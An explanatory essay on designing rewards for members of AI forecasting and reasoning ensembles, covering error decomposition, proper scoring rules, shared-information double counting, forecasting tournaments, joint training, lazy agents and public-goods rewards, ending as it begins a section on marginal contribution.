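# Rewarding the members of an AI ensemble so that their joint judgment improves

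## How individual accuracy and group accuracy come apart

An AI ensemble is a group of models or agents that answer the same question, together with a rule that combines their answers into one. Forecasting systems average the probabilities that several language models give for an event, and question-answering systems often take a vote. Each participant is a *member*, whether it is a model, an agent, a debater or a person. A member's *report* is the number, probability or choice it submits. The *aggregator* is the combining rule, such as an average, a vote or a market price, and its output is the *joint forecast*. The correct answer, or *ground truth*, may become known later. An inflation figure comes out on a fixed date, but we may never learn what an untried policy would have done, in which case we can't score the reports against the truth.

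The quality of an ensemble's joint forecast depends partly on how accurate each member is and partly on how much the members' errors cancel out when their reports are combined. The obvious way to reward members is to compare each report with ground truth and give more for a smaller error, but this rewards only individual accuracy.

### The arithmetic of an average

For an average, the relation is exact. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, though it holds for any set of numerical reports:

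group squared error = mean individual squared error − variance of the reports around their mean

With N reports xᵢ, their mean x̄ and the truth y, this is

(x̄ − y)² = (1/N) Σ(xᵢ − y)² − (1/N) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

To prove this, we split each error xᵢ − y into (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y), square it and average over the members. The cross term is zero because deviations from the mean sum to zero.

Suppose the truth is 100, and compare two panels of three members.

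| Reports | Average | Mean individual squared error | Variance of the reports | Group squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 116 | 102 | 118.7 | 114.7 | 4 |
| 104, 105, 106 | 105 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 25 |

The members of the lower panel are, on average, more than four times as accurate by squared error as those of the upper panel, but their joint answer is six times worse. In the upper panel, the errors fall on both sides of the truth and nearly cancel. In the lower panel, every estimate is a little too high, so averaging can't remove the shared error.

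An individual score can reward a change that makes the group less accurate. If only the member at 90 in the upper panel changes its report, to 104, its squared error falls from 100 to 16, so its individual score improves. But the group's squared error rises from 4 to 44.4, because the low report had been offsetting the high one. If only the member at 116 changes its report instead, to 106, its own error falls and the group's falls too, from 4 to 1.8. A small step toward the truth helps the group when the member errs on the same side as the average and hurts it when the member errs on the opposite side, but an individual score rewards the step equally in both cases.

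*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compares two possible objectives, the average of the members' losses and the loss of their average prediction. The difference between them is the diversity term, which for squared error is the variance in the formula above. Only group reward includes this term, so jointly trained models can inflate it by biasing their outputs in opposite directions (the "learner collusion" of the title).

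Disagreement is not valuable in itself, however. Adding random noise to every report raises the variance term, but raises the individual errors by slightly more. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) therefore argue against maximizing diversity and treat it as one side of a trade-off. In one of their experiments, on images of handwritten digits, an ensemble of small networks was clearly more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but did worse because its members were much weaker.

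### Votes

The formula above applies only to squared error and a plain average, and Wood and colleagues complain that people wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They prove counterparts for other losses, each with its own way of combining the members' outputs. For the logarithmic loss, this is a normalized geometric mean of the probabilities. They also prove that no counterpart of this kind exists for votes scored as right or wrong, where the effect of disagreement depends on which answer is correct. If two of three members choose the right answer from two options, the vote is right and the group beats its average member. If only one does, the members disagree just as much, but the vote is wrong and the group does worse than its average member.

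Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, analyzes when adding a weaker model to a stronger one improves their joint accuracy. The vote can correct errors on questions that only the weaker model gets right, but it can also introduce errors on questions that only the stronger model gets right. The gain from pooling is approximately the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced. If the stronger model is right on 80% of questions and the weaker on 70%, the share of questions that only the stronger model gets right is exactly 10 percentage points larger than the share that only the weaker model gets right, whatever the correlation between the two models. Adding the weaker model therefore helps only if the vote corrects errors on a larger share of the first group of questions than it introduces on the second.

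Beating the average member is also a weak test, because the group can still do worse than its best member. In the upper panel of the table, one member reported exactly 100 and did better than the group. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from 30 language models and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. A majority vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of trios. The share rose to about 19% when Kim picked the best member on half the questions and ran the comparison on the other half. Yet every trio had questions that the best member missed and another member got right, so the group had knowledge that was mostly lost in the vote.

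### The effective number of members

On one question, it matters on which side of the truth the errors fall. Over many questions the corresponding quantity is the *error correlation*, ρ, the degree to which members are wrong on the same questions. Suppose that N members have errors averaging zero, all with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The average of their reports then has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. An average of n independent members would have σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members:

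n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten members with ρ = 0.7 count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent members. That value of ρ is realistic, since Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured it among copies of one language model in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Forty such members count as only 1.41, and no number of them can exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already found such limits to be "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that even a million identical networks hold no more information than one. They add that a member can be so correlated with the rest that its best weight in the average is zero.

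The same algebra shows how much similarity between members can raise the group's error. Ten members with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 between their errors produce a group error of 0.73. Ten members with a variance of 2 but a correlation of 0.2 produce 0.56. A reward that made members more accurate by steering them all toward the same sources and reasoning could therefore make the ensemble less accurate. If anything, the formula understates the similar group's error, because it assumes that errors average out to zero. A bias that all members share stays in the average however many members there are.

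### Scores that reward honesty

So far we have treated the members' reports as fixed, but a reward also affects what members choose to report. The standard tool for keeping reports honest is the *proper scoring rule*, a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who believes Q and reports P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if the two are equal only when P = Q.

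The best-known example comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system". The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on p, so the forecaster minimizes the expected score by reporting p = q.

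In Brier's own example, it rains on 3 days out of 10, and the forecaster cannot tell one day from another. If the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, saying 0.3 every day gives an average penalty of 0.21, saying 0.2 gives 0.22, and ruling out rain gives 0.30. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his original figures are twice as large.) If the penalty is the unsquared gap, the forecaster does better by ruling out rain, which still gives 0.30, than by honestly saying 0.3, which now gives 0.42.

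Economists call a scheme *incentive-compatible* when honest reporting maximizes a member's own expected reward. Scoring each member with the Brier score is incentive-compatible, at least when the member cares only about the score. But this property concerns only whether members report their beliefs honestly, not whether they form those beliefs from different evidence, and no member's reward includes the variance term in the decomposition.

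### Three routes from a reward to a model

The proofs about scoring rules assume that an agent holds a belief, knows the rule and gives the report with the highest expected score. A reward can reach an AI member in three ways, and this assumption fits each differently.

In training, the reward changes the model's weights. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), for instance, describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on forecasting questions with the negative Brier score as its reward. Such a model doesn't need to understand the scoring rule, because it samples answers and the training update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The theorem identifies the optimum of this process, but a training run may stop well short of it.

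The choice of rule still matters. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that a standard reward for training reasoning models depends only on whether the answer is correct. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model does best by putting all its probability on a single option. *SanSi* (2026) says this reward "trains the answer, not the probability". Subtracting the probability the model gave to its sampled answer from the reward fixes this, as *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows. Let pₐ be the probability of option a, let cₐ be 1 if a is correct and 0 otherwise, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the weights. The average update is then Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = −½∇Σ(pₐ − cₐ)², which is a gradient descent step on half the Brier score.

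Even among strictly proper scoring rules, the choice of rule affects what a model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same open model under five such rules and tested each version on 965 new questions. All five had Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.173, better than the untrained model's 0.186. Their calibration differed much more. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.043 under the logarithmic rule and 0.095 under a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison rests on one training run per rule, so the small differences may be chance. The researchers also left out two common training techniques, rescaling rewards within each group of samples and penalizing drift from the original model, because either could distort the incentive to report honest probabilities.

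A score can also be used to decide which models stay in the ensemble. The models do not respond to the reward in this case, so the score only has to pick useful members. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) divided five forecasts per question among five models, trying every split that gave no model more than three. They tested the teams on 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but excluding it lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they scored it on and give no confidence intervals, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their size.

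Selecting members also requires a fair comparison, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that average scores are directly comparable only between forecasters who faced the same questions. The usual correction is a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, but skill scores are generally improper even when they are based on a proper score.

The developer can also state the reward in the prompt and leave the model to respond. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer, a stated penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In principle the theorems fit this approach best, because the model knows the rule, but they also require the model to act on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt promised 1 point for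 a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should therefore increase abstention, but when the prompt listed "I abstain" as a permitted reply, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. At t = 0.75, adding that line to the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%, so these models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the value of t. Larger models did better in an earlier case study that Moon cites. Four frontier models abstained more as t rose, though at high thresholds all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

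### The rival schemes

Schemes for rewarding an ensemble differ in what they reward. Individual scoring rewards each member for its own report, ideally with a proper scoring rule. Group-based reward gives every member the group's score, or gives each its *marginal contribution*, which is the group's result with that member minus the result without it. Under a *market scoring rule*, members take turns changing a shared forecast, and each receives the change in score that its move produced. In a *wagering mechanism*, members submit a stake with each report and are rewarded according to how their scores compare with the others'. *Peer prediction* needs no ground truth and rewards a report for its statistical relation to other members' reports. Reputation schemes use past scores to set each member's *reputation weight*, its influence on the next joint forecast.

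## The case for scoring each member on its own accuracy

The main advantage of scoring each member with a proper score is that honesty pays whatever the other members know or report. A member needs no model of the group, and it doesn't have to know how many members there are or how the aggregator combines their reports. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, in which honesty may pay only as long as the others are honest too. (It covers members that act alone. A coalition that coordinates its reports and splits the rewards can earn more.)

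Individual scores also show who deserves credit. A member's score can fall because of its own report or bad luck, but not because of another member's mistake. A developer can score a model before the rest of the ensemble exists, and the score remains valid after other members join or leave.

The scheme also lets the developer try different rules for combining the honest reports without changing any member's incentives. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, therefore describe a reward scheme as complementing an aggregation algorithm rather than replacing it. They note that methods such as the extremized mean, which moves the average probability away from 50%, consistently beat the simple average in practice.

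A simple average can be a poor way to combine individually scored reports. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to prediction markets or to polls that ranked them by Brier score. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons of the experiment. A later comparison, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), found that a market and team-based polls were statistically tied, and that small elite crowds were more accurate than large ones. An organizer needs individual scores to identify such an elite. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, used them to pick the top 2% of its participants as "superforecasters".

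### Counting shared evidence too often

Honest reports can still combine badly. Suppose nine members estimate the same quantity. They all see one common signal, such as a published analysis, and each also sees a private signal. The ten signals have independent errors with variance 1, and the members have no other information (a flat prior). A member's two signals are equally reliable, so its best estimate is their average, which has an error variance of 0.5. A proper score rewards the member for reporting exactly that average.

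The mean of the nine reports is c/2 + s̄/2, where c is the common signal and s̄ is the average of the private ones. Its error variance is 1/4 + (1/4)(1/9), or 0.278. The group would do much better if its members ignored the common signal.

| What each member reports | Member's error variance | Group's error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its two signals (honest) | 0.5 | 0.278 |
| Private signal only | 1 | 0.111 |
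| 10% common signal, 90% private signal | 0.82 | 0.1 |

The ten signals are equally reliable, so the best joint estimate gives each a weight of one tenth. Averaging the honest reports gives the common signal a weight of one half, because every member counts it. A simple average matches the best estimate only if each member lets its own error variance rise from 0.5 to 0.82, and no score for individual accuracy would reward that.

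The problem appears only in groups of more than three. With two members, averaging honest reports gives a lower error variance than averaging private signals (0.375 against 0.5), and with three the two methods tie. As more members join, the error variance of the averaged reports never falls below 0.25, while that of the averaged signals approaches zero.

*Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) gives a general formula for the expected error when honest reports are averaged: (1 − pω)(s − θ). Here θ is the true value, s is the estimate that the shared information supports, p is the fraction of members who also have a private signal, and ω is the weight those members give it. In our example p is 1 and ω is ½, so half of the error in the common signal remains, however large the group. If only a third of the members had a private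 signal, five sixths would remain.

### What the aggregator must know

Defenders of individual scoring can reply that the members have done their job and that the aggregator should correct the double counting. The correction is easy if the aggregator can see the common signal and knows how reliable it is compared with the private ones. In the example, the optimal estimate is 1.8 times the average report minus 0.8c, and both multipliers depend on that relative reliability.

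An aggregator that sees only the nine reports can't make this correction. If the common signal is 2 units too high, all nine reports rise by 1, just as they would if the truth were 1 unit higher. Extremizing handles the special case where the shared information is a starting point the aggregator also knows, such as 50%.

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes also asking each member to predict the average of the others' reports. In our example, a member with private signal sᵢ expects the others' private signals to match its own best estimate, so it predicts an average of ¾c + ¼sᵢ. This prediction gives more weight to the common signal than the member's own report does. The difference between the average report f and the average prediction g therefore points away from the shared information, and the aggregator can move its estimate in that direction. This method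 is called pivoting.

The "minimal pivot" adds the gap once, giving 2f − g. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes adding it twice, giving 3f − 2g. In the example, the minimal pivot cuts the group's error variance from 0.278 to 0.125, and Rilling's version cuts it to 0.111. The ideal multiple depends on p and ω, which the aggregator usually doesn't know. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd, 2 is the largest multiple that gives an expected squared error no higher than the simple average's, whatever p and ω are.

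Rilling also tried the method on twelve sets of human estimates, and it beat the simple average on all of them. The typical error fell by about 27% in one coin-flipping task but by 3% or less for basketball games. So the aggregator can undo much of the double counting, but only if members can predict one another, a requirement that individual scoring was supposed to avoid. The developer of an AI ensemble may find it easier to correct for double counting because it knows which documents it gave to every model, though it will know much less about what the models share from training.

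No aggregator can recover information that the members never gathered. Suppose each of nine members has seen only the common signal and can consult one more equally reliable source, either a private one or one that the other eight also read. Either choice cuts the member's error variance from 1 to 0.5, so an individual score rewards both equally. If all nine consult the same second source, the group's error variance is 0.5, and no method of combining their reports can reduce it. If they consult nine different sources, an ideal aggregator can reduce it to 0.1.

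### Contests that only the best score wins

Witkowski and colleagues observe that organizers rarely pay forecasters their scores outside laboratories, and that most real forecasting settings are competitions with prizes only for those at the top. One large prize attracts more attention than many small ones and costs less to administer. But a forecaster who cares only about winning no longer tries to maximize their expected score.

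Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes it is 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, so she expects to win with probability 0.8. Her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0225. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* shows that competitive forecasters should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1 in this way. Some contestants do plan around their rivals. In an interview with Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, the winner of its 2017 basketball contest said he had modeled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

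In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved that honesty is not always the best strategy even over many questions, as many people had assumed it would be, because a forecaster who is far ahead gains by hedging. Suppose each of 32 events has a 0.9 probability of going the way the best forecaster expects, and her rivals know nothing and always report 0.5. If she honestly reports 0.9, she wins as long as no more than 9 events surprise her. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is worse, but she still wins with as many as 12 surprises. She expects only about three, so hedging gains her very little, but the contest gives her no reason to be honest. The researchers also found that two contestants stay close to honest when each thinks it can win and is sufficiently unsure what the other will report.

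Exaggeration does not always harm the group. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2011) analyzes a contest in which the forecast closest to the outcome wins and each forecaster has one common and one private signal. An honest report relies partly on the common signal, so it tends to lie near everyone else's. A forecaster who puts extra weight on the private signal will be further from the outcome on average, but will have fewer rivals nearby when the forecast does land close.

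Let m be the precision (one divided by the variance) of the shared information and n that of a private signal, in units that give the outcome's own random variation a precision of 1. An honest forecaster gives the private signal a weight of n/(m + n). In a very large crowd, if n is at most 1, the equilibrium weight is

w = (√(n² + 4nm(m + 1)) − n) / 2m

If m and n are both 1, the honest weight on the private signal is ½ and the equilibrium weight is 1. Contestants ignore the common signal, as in the table's private-signal row, which makes the group more accurate even though each contestant is less accurate. If n is above 1, the private signals are so close together that contestants add random noise to stand out, and the noise cancels out in the average of a large crowd.

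Peker tested whether small contests have this effect. Participants predicted the number of heads in 100 flips of a biased coin, after seeing ten flips that everyone saw and ten of their own. In ten-person contests with an £18 prize for the closest prediction, they departed from their best estimates more often than participants paid for their own accuracy. But they moved toward the shared flips almost as often as away from them, so on average their reports did not shift toward their private information. Paying for the crowd's accuracy did produce a shift. Peker's explanation is that contestants exaggerate to avoid sharing the prize, and ties are unlikely among ten people. An ensemble of five or ten models would be no larger, so a developer shouldn't count on a contest to correct double counting.

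### A lottery over scores

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can be strictly incentive-compatible. A contest has a finite number of possible winners but an infinite number of possible reports, so honesty can't always be strictly better than every alternative. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. With n forecasters and a proper score Rᵢ between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score, forecaster i wins with probability

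1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − average score of the other forecasters)

These probabilities always sum to 1. A forecaster can't influence the term that the formula subtracts, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her expected score. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the forecaster who believes 0.8 estimates her chance at 50.5% if both report honestly and 49.4% if she reports 0.95 instead. Dividing each score by the total of all scores would also produce probabilities, but honest reporting would no longer be guaranteed to be the best strategy, because the total can differ between outcomes.

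The drawback is that luck plays a large part. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Another version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. But Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, cite a result that this method needs on the order of n log n questions, whereas picking the highest total score among honest forecasters needs on the order of log n. They know of no meaningful competition that has used the lottery method.

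Srinivasan and colleagues propose a deterministic method that scores each forecaster against the combination of the others' predictions that proves best in hindsight, instead of against the outcome. A forecast of 6% therefore loses little if an event with a 5% probability happens. On real forecasting data, this method predicted later performance better than the standard ranking did, though the researchers did not analyze its incentives directly. It could suit an ensemble poorly, because a member that alone knows something important will differ from the others' combined forecast and may lose points for it.

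A developer who trains models can avoid these problems by giving each member its own score instead of picking a winner, since rewarding one member doesn't reduce the reward available to the others.

### AI forecasting tournaments

Metaculus runs a tournament for AI forecasters with $50,000 in prizes every four months and one with $1,000 every two weeks, according to its *FutureEval*. In the spring 2026 tournament, which drew 111 bots, Metaculus scored the entrants individually and formed "teams" only in the analysis, by aggregating their predictions, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Defenders of individual scoring recommend much the same separation of scoring from aggregation. Metaculus also hid professional forecasters' predictions so that the bots couldn't copy them. Such copying is a risk under individual rewards. In an experiment with people by Bazazi, von Zimmermann and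 colleagues (2019), reported in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, participants with individual rewards converged on the group's mean when they could see it.

Metaculus compared its own bots by their peer scores over 327 questions. A peer score is a forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average of the others' scores on the same question. As in the lottery formula, the forecaster doesn't control the subtracted term, so honest reporting still maximizes the expected score.

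The prize rule can undo the incentive to report honestly. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus made prizes proportional to the square of the total score. The top bot scored 4,020 and won $9,658, while the runner-up scored 2,737 and won $4,477. Under such a rule, a bot certain to score 1,000 points could double its expected prize by taking a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 2,000. The rule therefore favors risky reports over honest ones, though less strongly than a contest with a single winner does.

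*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a competition that scores AI agents on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each agent first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals the forecasts only after the deadline, so rivals can't copy them. The agent receives a Brier score and an "Alpha Score", which is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's own. An agent that repeats the market price gets an Alpha Score of zero. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true edge of 0.02 over the market with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved questions, and an edge of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

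The Alpha Score rewards agents for having information that the market price doesn't reflect, but it doesn't account for what the other agents know. If ten agents find the same mistake in the market price, all ten get full credit, even though the tenth gives the aggregator no new information.

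## The case for rewarding the group's result

If the joint forecast is what matters, the developer can reward it directly. Under group reward, a member can earn more only by improving the joint forecast. The developer doesn't have to decide how much diversity is useful, because the group's score already reflects how far the members' errors cancel.

Consider again the nine members who each see one common signal and one private signal. Individual scoring leads each of them to weight the two equally, which gives their average an error variance of 0.278. Suppose the developer instead pays every member for the accuracy of the average. If member i gives the common signal a weight of wᵢ, and w̄ is the mean of these weights, the group's error variance is

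w̄² + (1/81) Σ(1 − wᵢ)²

This expression has a single minimum, where every weight is 0.1. The variance there is 0.1, the lowest possible with the ten signals. Peker's participants moved toward this minimum when he paid them for the crowd's accuracy.

In exchange, the developer gives up honest reports. A member that puts 90% of the weight on its private signal is not reporting its best estimate. The right weight also depends on the group's size (with 19 members it would be 0.05), so members have to adapt whenever the developer adds a model or changes the aggregator.

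### A stable optimum that learning can miss

The economist Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that in common-interest games, where all players receive the same payoff, the best joint strategy is always an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. For an ensemble rewarded for the group's result, the best joint strategy is the one with the highest expected group score. If one member changes its strategy, the expected group score can't rise above that maximum, so the member's own expected reward can't rise either. The argument holds for any aggregator and any number of members.

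Rewarding the group's result doesn't rule out worse equilibria, however. Suppose five members vote between options A and B, and all of them vote for A regardless of their evidence. If one member starts voting on its evidence, A still wins by at least four votes to one, so nobody's reward changes. This is called an uninformative equilibrium, because members ignore their evidence and none gains by changing alone. The group's score could improve only if at least three members changed together. A training method that tests changes to one member at a time would find no change that raises the reward.

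### Networks trained on the ensemble's own loss

Neural networks allow a direct test of group reward, because a developer can train several networks to minimize the loss of their averaged prediction. Jeffares and colleagues compared this joint training with separate training on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. They tried eight network designs, in ensembles of three to ten, and separate training was more accurate every time. Five ResNet-18 networks together classified 68.10% of test images correctly when trained separately and 62.74% when trained jointly. Across the eight designs, the gap ranged from 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points.

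Their explanation is learner collusion. Suppose the truth is 100 and two networks both predict 103, so the group's squared error is 9. If one prediction is then biased up by 10 and the other down by 10, to 113 and 93, the average is still 103 and the group's error is still 9. The mean individual error rises from 9 to 109, but the variance of the predictions rises from 0 to 100, and the two changes cancel. The group loss therefore doesn't penalize such biases, and training can use them to fit the training examples. On new examples, the biases may no longer cancel.

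Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of this on four sets of tabular data. As they moved the training objective toward the pure group loss, the variance among the networks rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each network's constant bias, which leaves the average unchanged, removed about half of that variance. Dropping some networks at random hurt the jointly trained ensembles much more than it hurt the other ensembles. In separate tests on small images, joint training produced a larger gap between training loss and test loss.

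The evidence that the networks offset one another is strong, but the link to poor test results is less direct. Constant biases cancel on new data just as they do on old data, so they don't make the full ensemble less accurate, though they do make it fragile when a member drops out. The poor test results must come from biases that vary with the input, which are harder to measure.

A newer explanation is that joint training neglects some members. Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, studied ensembles that average their members' probabilities and score the result with the logarithmic loss. Each example there affects a member in proportion to its "responsibility", which is the probability that member gave the correct answer divided by the sum of the probabilities all members gave that answer. If one member gives the correct answer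 a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, their responsibilities are 0.989 and 0.011, so the second member receives almost no training signal even though it has more to learn from the example.

In an ensemble of eight jointly trained versions of Llama 3.2-3B, one member had a responsibility below 0.01 on 75% of 10,042 test questions, where an equal share would be 0.125. With m members, mixing a small share β of their average individual loss into the group loss changes each responsibility r to (1 − β)r + β/m, so no member's signal can vanish. With β = 0.1, the ensemble's loss on unseen questions was lower than under the pure group loss for all four language models tested, and substantially lower for three. In a simpler statistical problem, training on the pure group loss had not converged after 10 million steps, while with β = 0.01 every run reached the same solution in about 100,000.

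Lin and colleagues regard this as a failure of optimization, because the pure group loss gave a worse group result even on the training data. If the members were colluding, the group would fit the training data well and other data poorly. But neglect can't explain the tests on tabular data, since the squared error of an average pushes every member's output equally. Collusion and neglect may both occur, in different settings.

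Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, also question the collusion account. They decoded speech from brain recordings by averaging a network's outputs over repeated recordings and training on the loss of the average. This beat the alternatives in six of seven settings. The exception was a set of recordings from one person who only imagined speaking, where averaging the predictions of a network trained on single recordings did better. But these results provide little evidence about collusion, because a single network processed every recording and so couldn't give one "member" a fixed upward bias and another a fixed downward bias.

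Later work has made joint training usable, but it does so by adding individual reward. Jeffares and colleagues anticipated this when they noted that collusion usually appeared only near the pure group loss, though their own first attempts to use that finding failed.

### Lazy agents

Teams of language models get much less information from a group reward than these networks do. The networks receive an exact gradient for every example, whereas a team may exchange many messages and then receive one number for its final answer. Shared rewards are still common. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works on agent teams and related topics. Of these, 10 used a shared reward, 15 a hybrid and 4 an individual one.

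A shared reward encourages free-riding, because a member that contributes nothing still receives the team's score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found what they call "lazy agents" in ReMA, a two-agent system. One agent plans and monitors while the other works through the problem, and they take turns until they reach an answer. Training gives every turn the same credit for the final result.

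The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much the probabilities for the next message changed. Both agents had influence before training, but during training the influence of the agent meant to do the reasoning fell almost to zero. That agent often returned a blank response or a summary of the plan. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, dropped from 75.0% to 74.4%.

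The researchers blame a detail of the training formula more than the shared reward. The formula divides each dialogue's update by its number of turns. Suppose two dialogues start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short dialogue and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short dialogue more unless each turn of the long one has at least three times the effect. Dialogues with a lazy agent had fewer turns early in training, so each of their turns got more weight.

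The formula favors short dialogues only when they succeed. Zhang and colleagues say that training also penalizes the short dialogue less when both dialogues fail, but dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger.

The remedy removes the division by turns, adds a reward for messages that influence the next step, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average accuracy over seven math benchmarks for two model sizes.

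| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 55.08% | 58.05% |
| Two agents, shared reward (ReMA) | 51.97% | 57.24% |
| Two agents, full remedy | 58.43% | 62.49% |

With a shared reward alone, two agents did worse than one. The averages weight every benchmark equally, so four more correct answers on a 30-problem contest account for 1.9 of the 5.25 points that the remedy gained over ReMA at the larger size. Still, the remedy did better than ReMA on all seven benchmarks at both sizes.

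The remedy needed the influence reward as well as the corrected formula. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.34% with the full remedy, 47.85% with the division by turns restored, and 45.31% without the influence reward. Each agent receives its own influence reward, but it is for changing what comes next, whether or not the change is an improvement. The rewards that depend on correctness are the shared reward for the final answer and a separate reward for restarts that raise the model's confidence in a right answer or lower it in a wrong one.

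### A public goods game for language models

Economists study free-riding with public goods games, in which each player bears the cost of its own contribution and everyone shares the benefit. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, built a reward for language models from such a game. Models answer in sequence, each seeing some or all of the earlier answers, and the last answer counts as the group's. Member i receives

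Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + γcᵢ²/B + (ρ/n)C − P (if C < B)

Here ℓᵢ is the member's effort, such as the text it generates, cᵢ is the quality score of its own contribution, C is the score of the final answer, and B is the score that counts as success. The n members share a benefit of ρC, and each loses P if the group fails. The constant γ sets a bonus for the member's own quality, so the scheme also includes some individual reward.

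If a member's payoff includes only its cost and its share of the benefit, raising the final score by one point earns it ρ/n, but it bears the whole cost. It will free-ride if that cost exceeds ρ/n. Liang and colleagues prove that when ρ is more than n times the highest cost per point, and γ and P are large enough, the game has exactly one equilibrium that remains stable at every step of the sequence, and in it every member contributes and the group succeeds. The theorem thus rules out free-riding mainly by assuming rewards that are large compared with the costs. It also assumes that every model's score is above zero whatever the model does, which assumes part of the conclusion.

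The experiments used three small models. When each saw only the previous answer, the scheme raised accuracy from 79% to 93% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 72% to 78% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But one of the models, Qwen3-8B, scored 92% on GSM8K by itself with a few worked examples in its prompt, so most of the GSM8K gain made up for what the team had lost by working in sequence. Accuracy also depended on the order of the models, falling as low as 48% on MMLU under the same scheme when the smallest model went last. The researchers switched the whole scheme on or off, so the results don't show which term of the reward raised accuracy.

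### Paying for marginal contribution

A more direct answer to free-riding is to pay each member its marginal contribution. With G as the group's score, member i receives

Dᵢ = G(all members) − G(all members except i)

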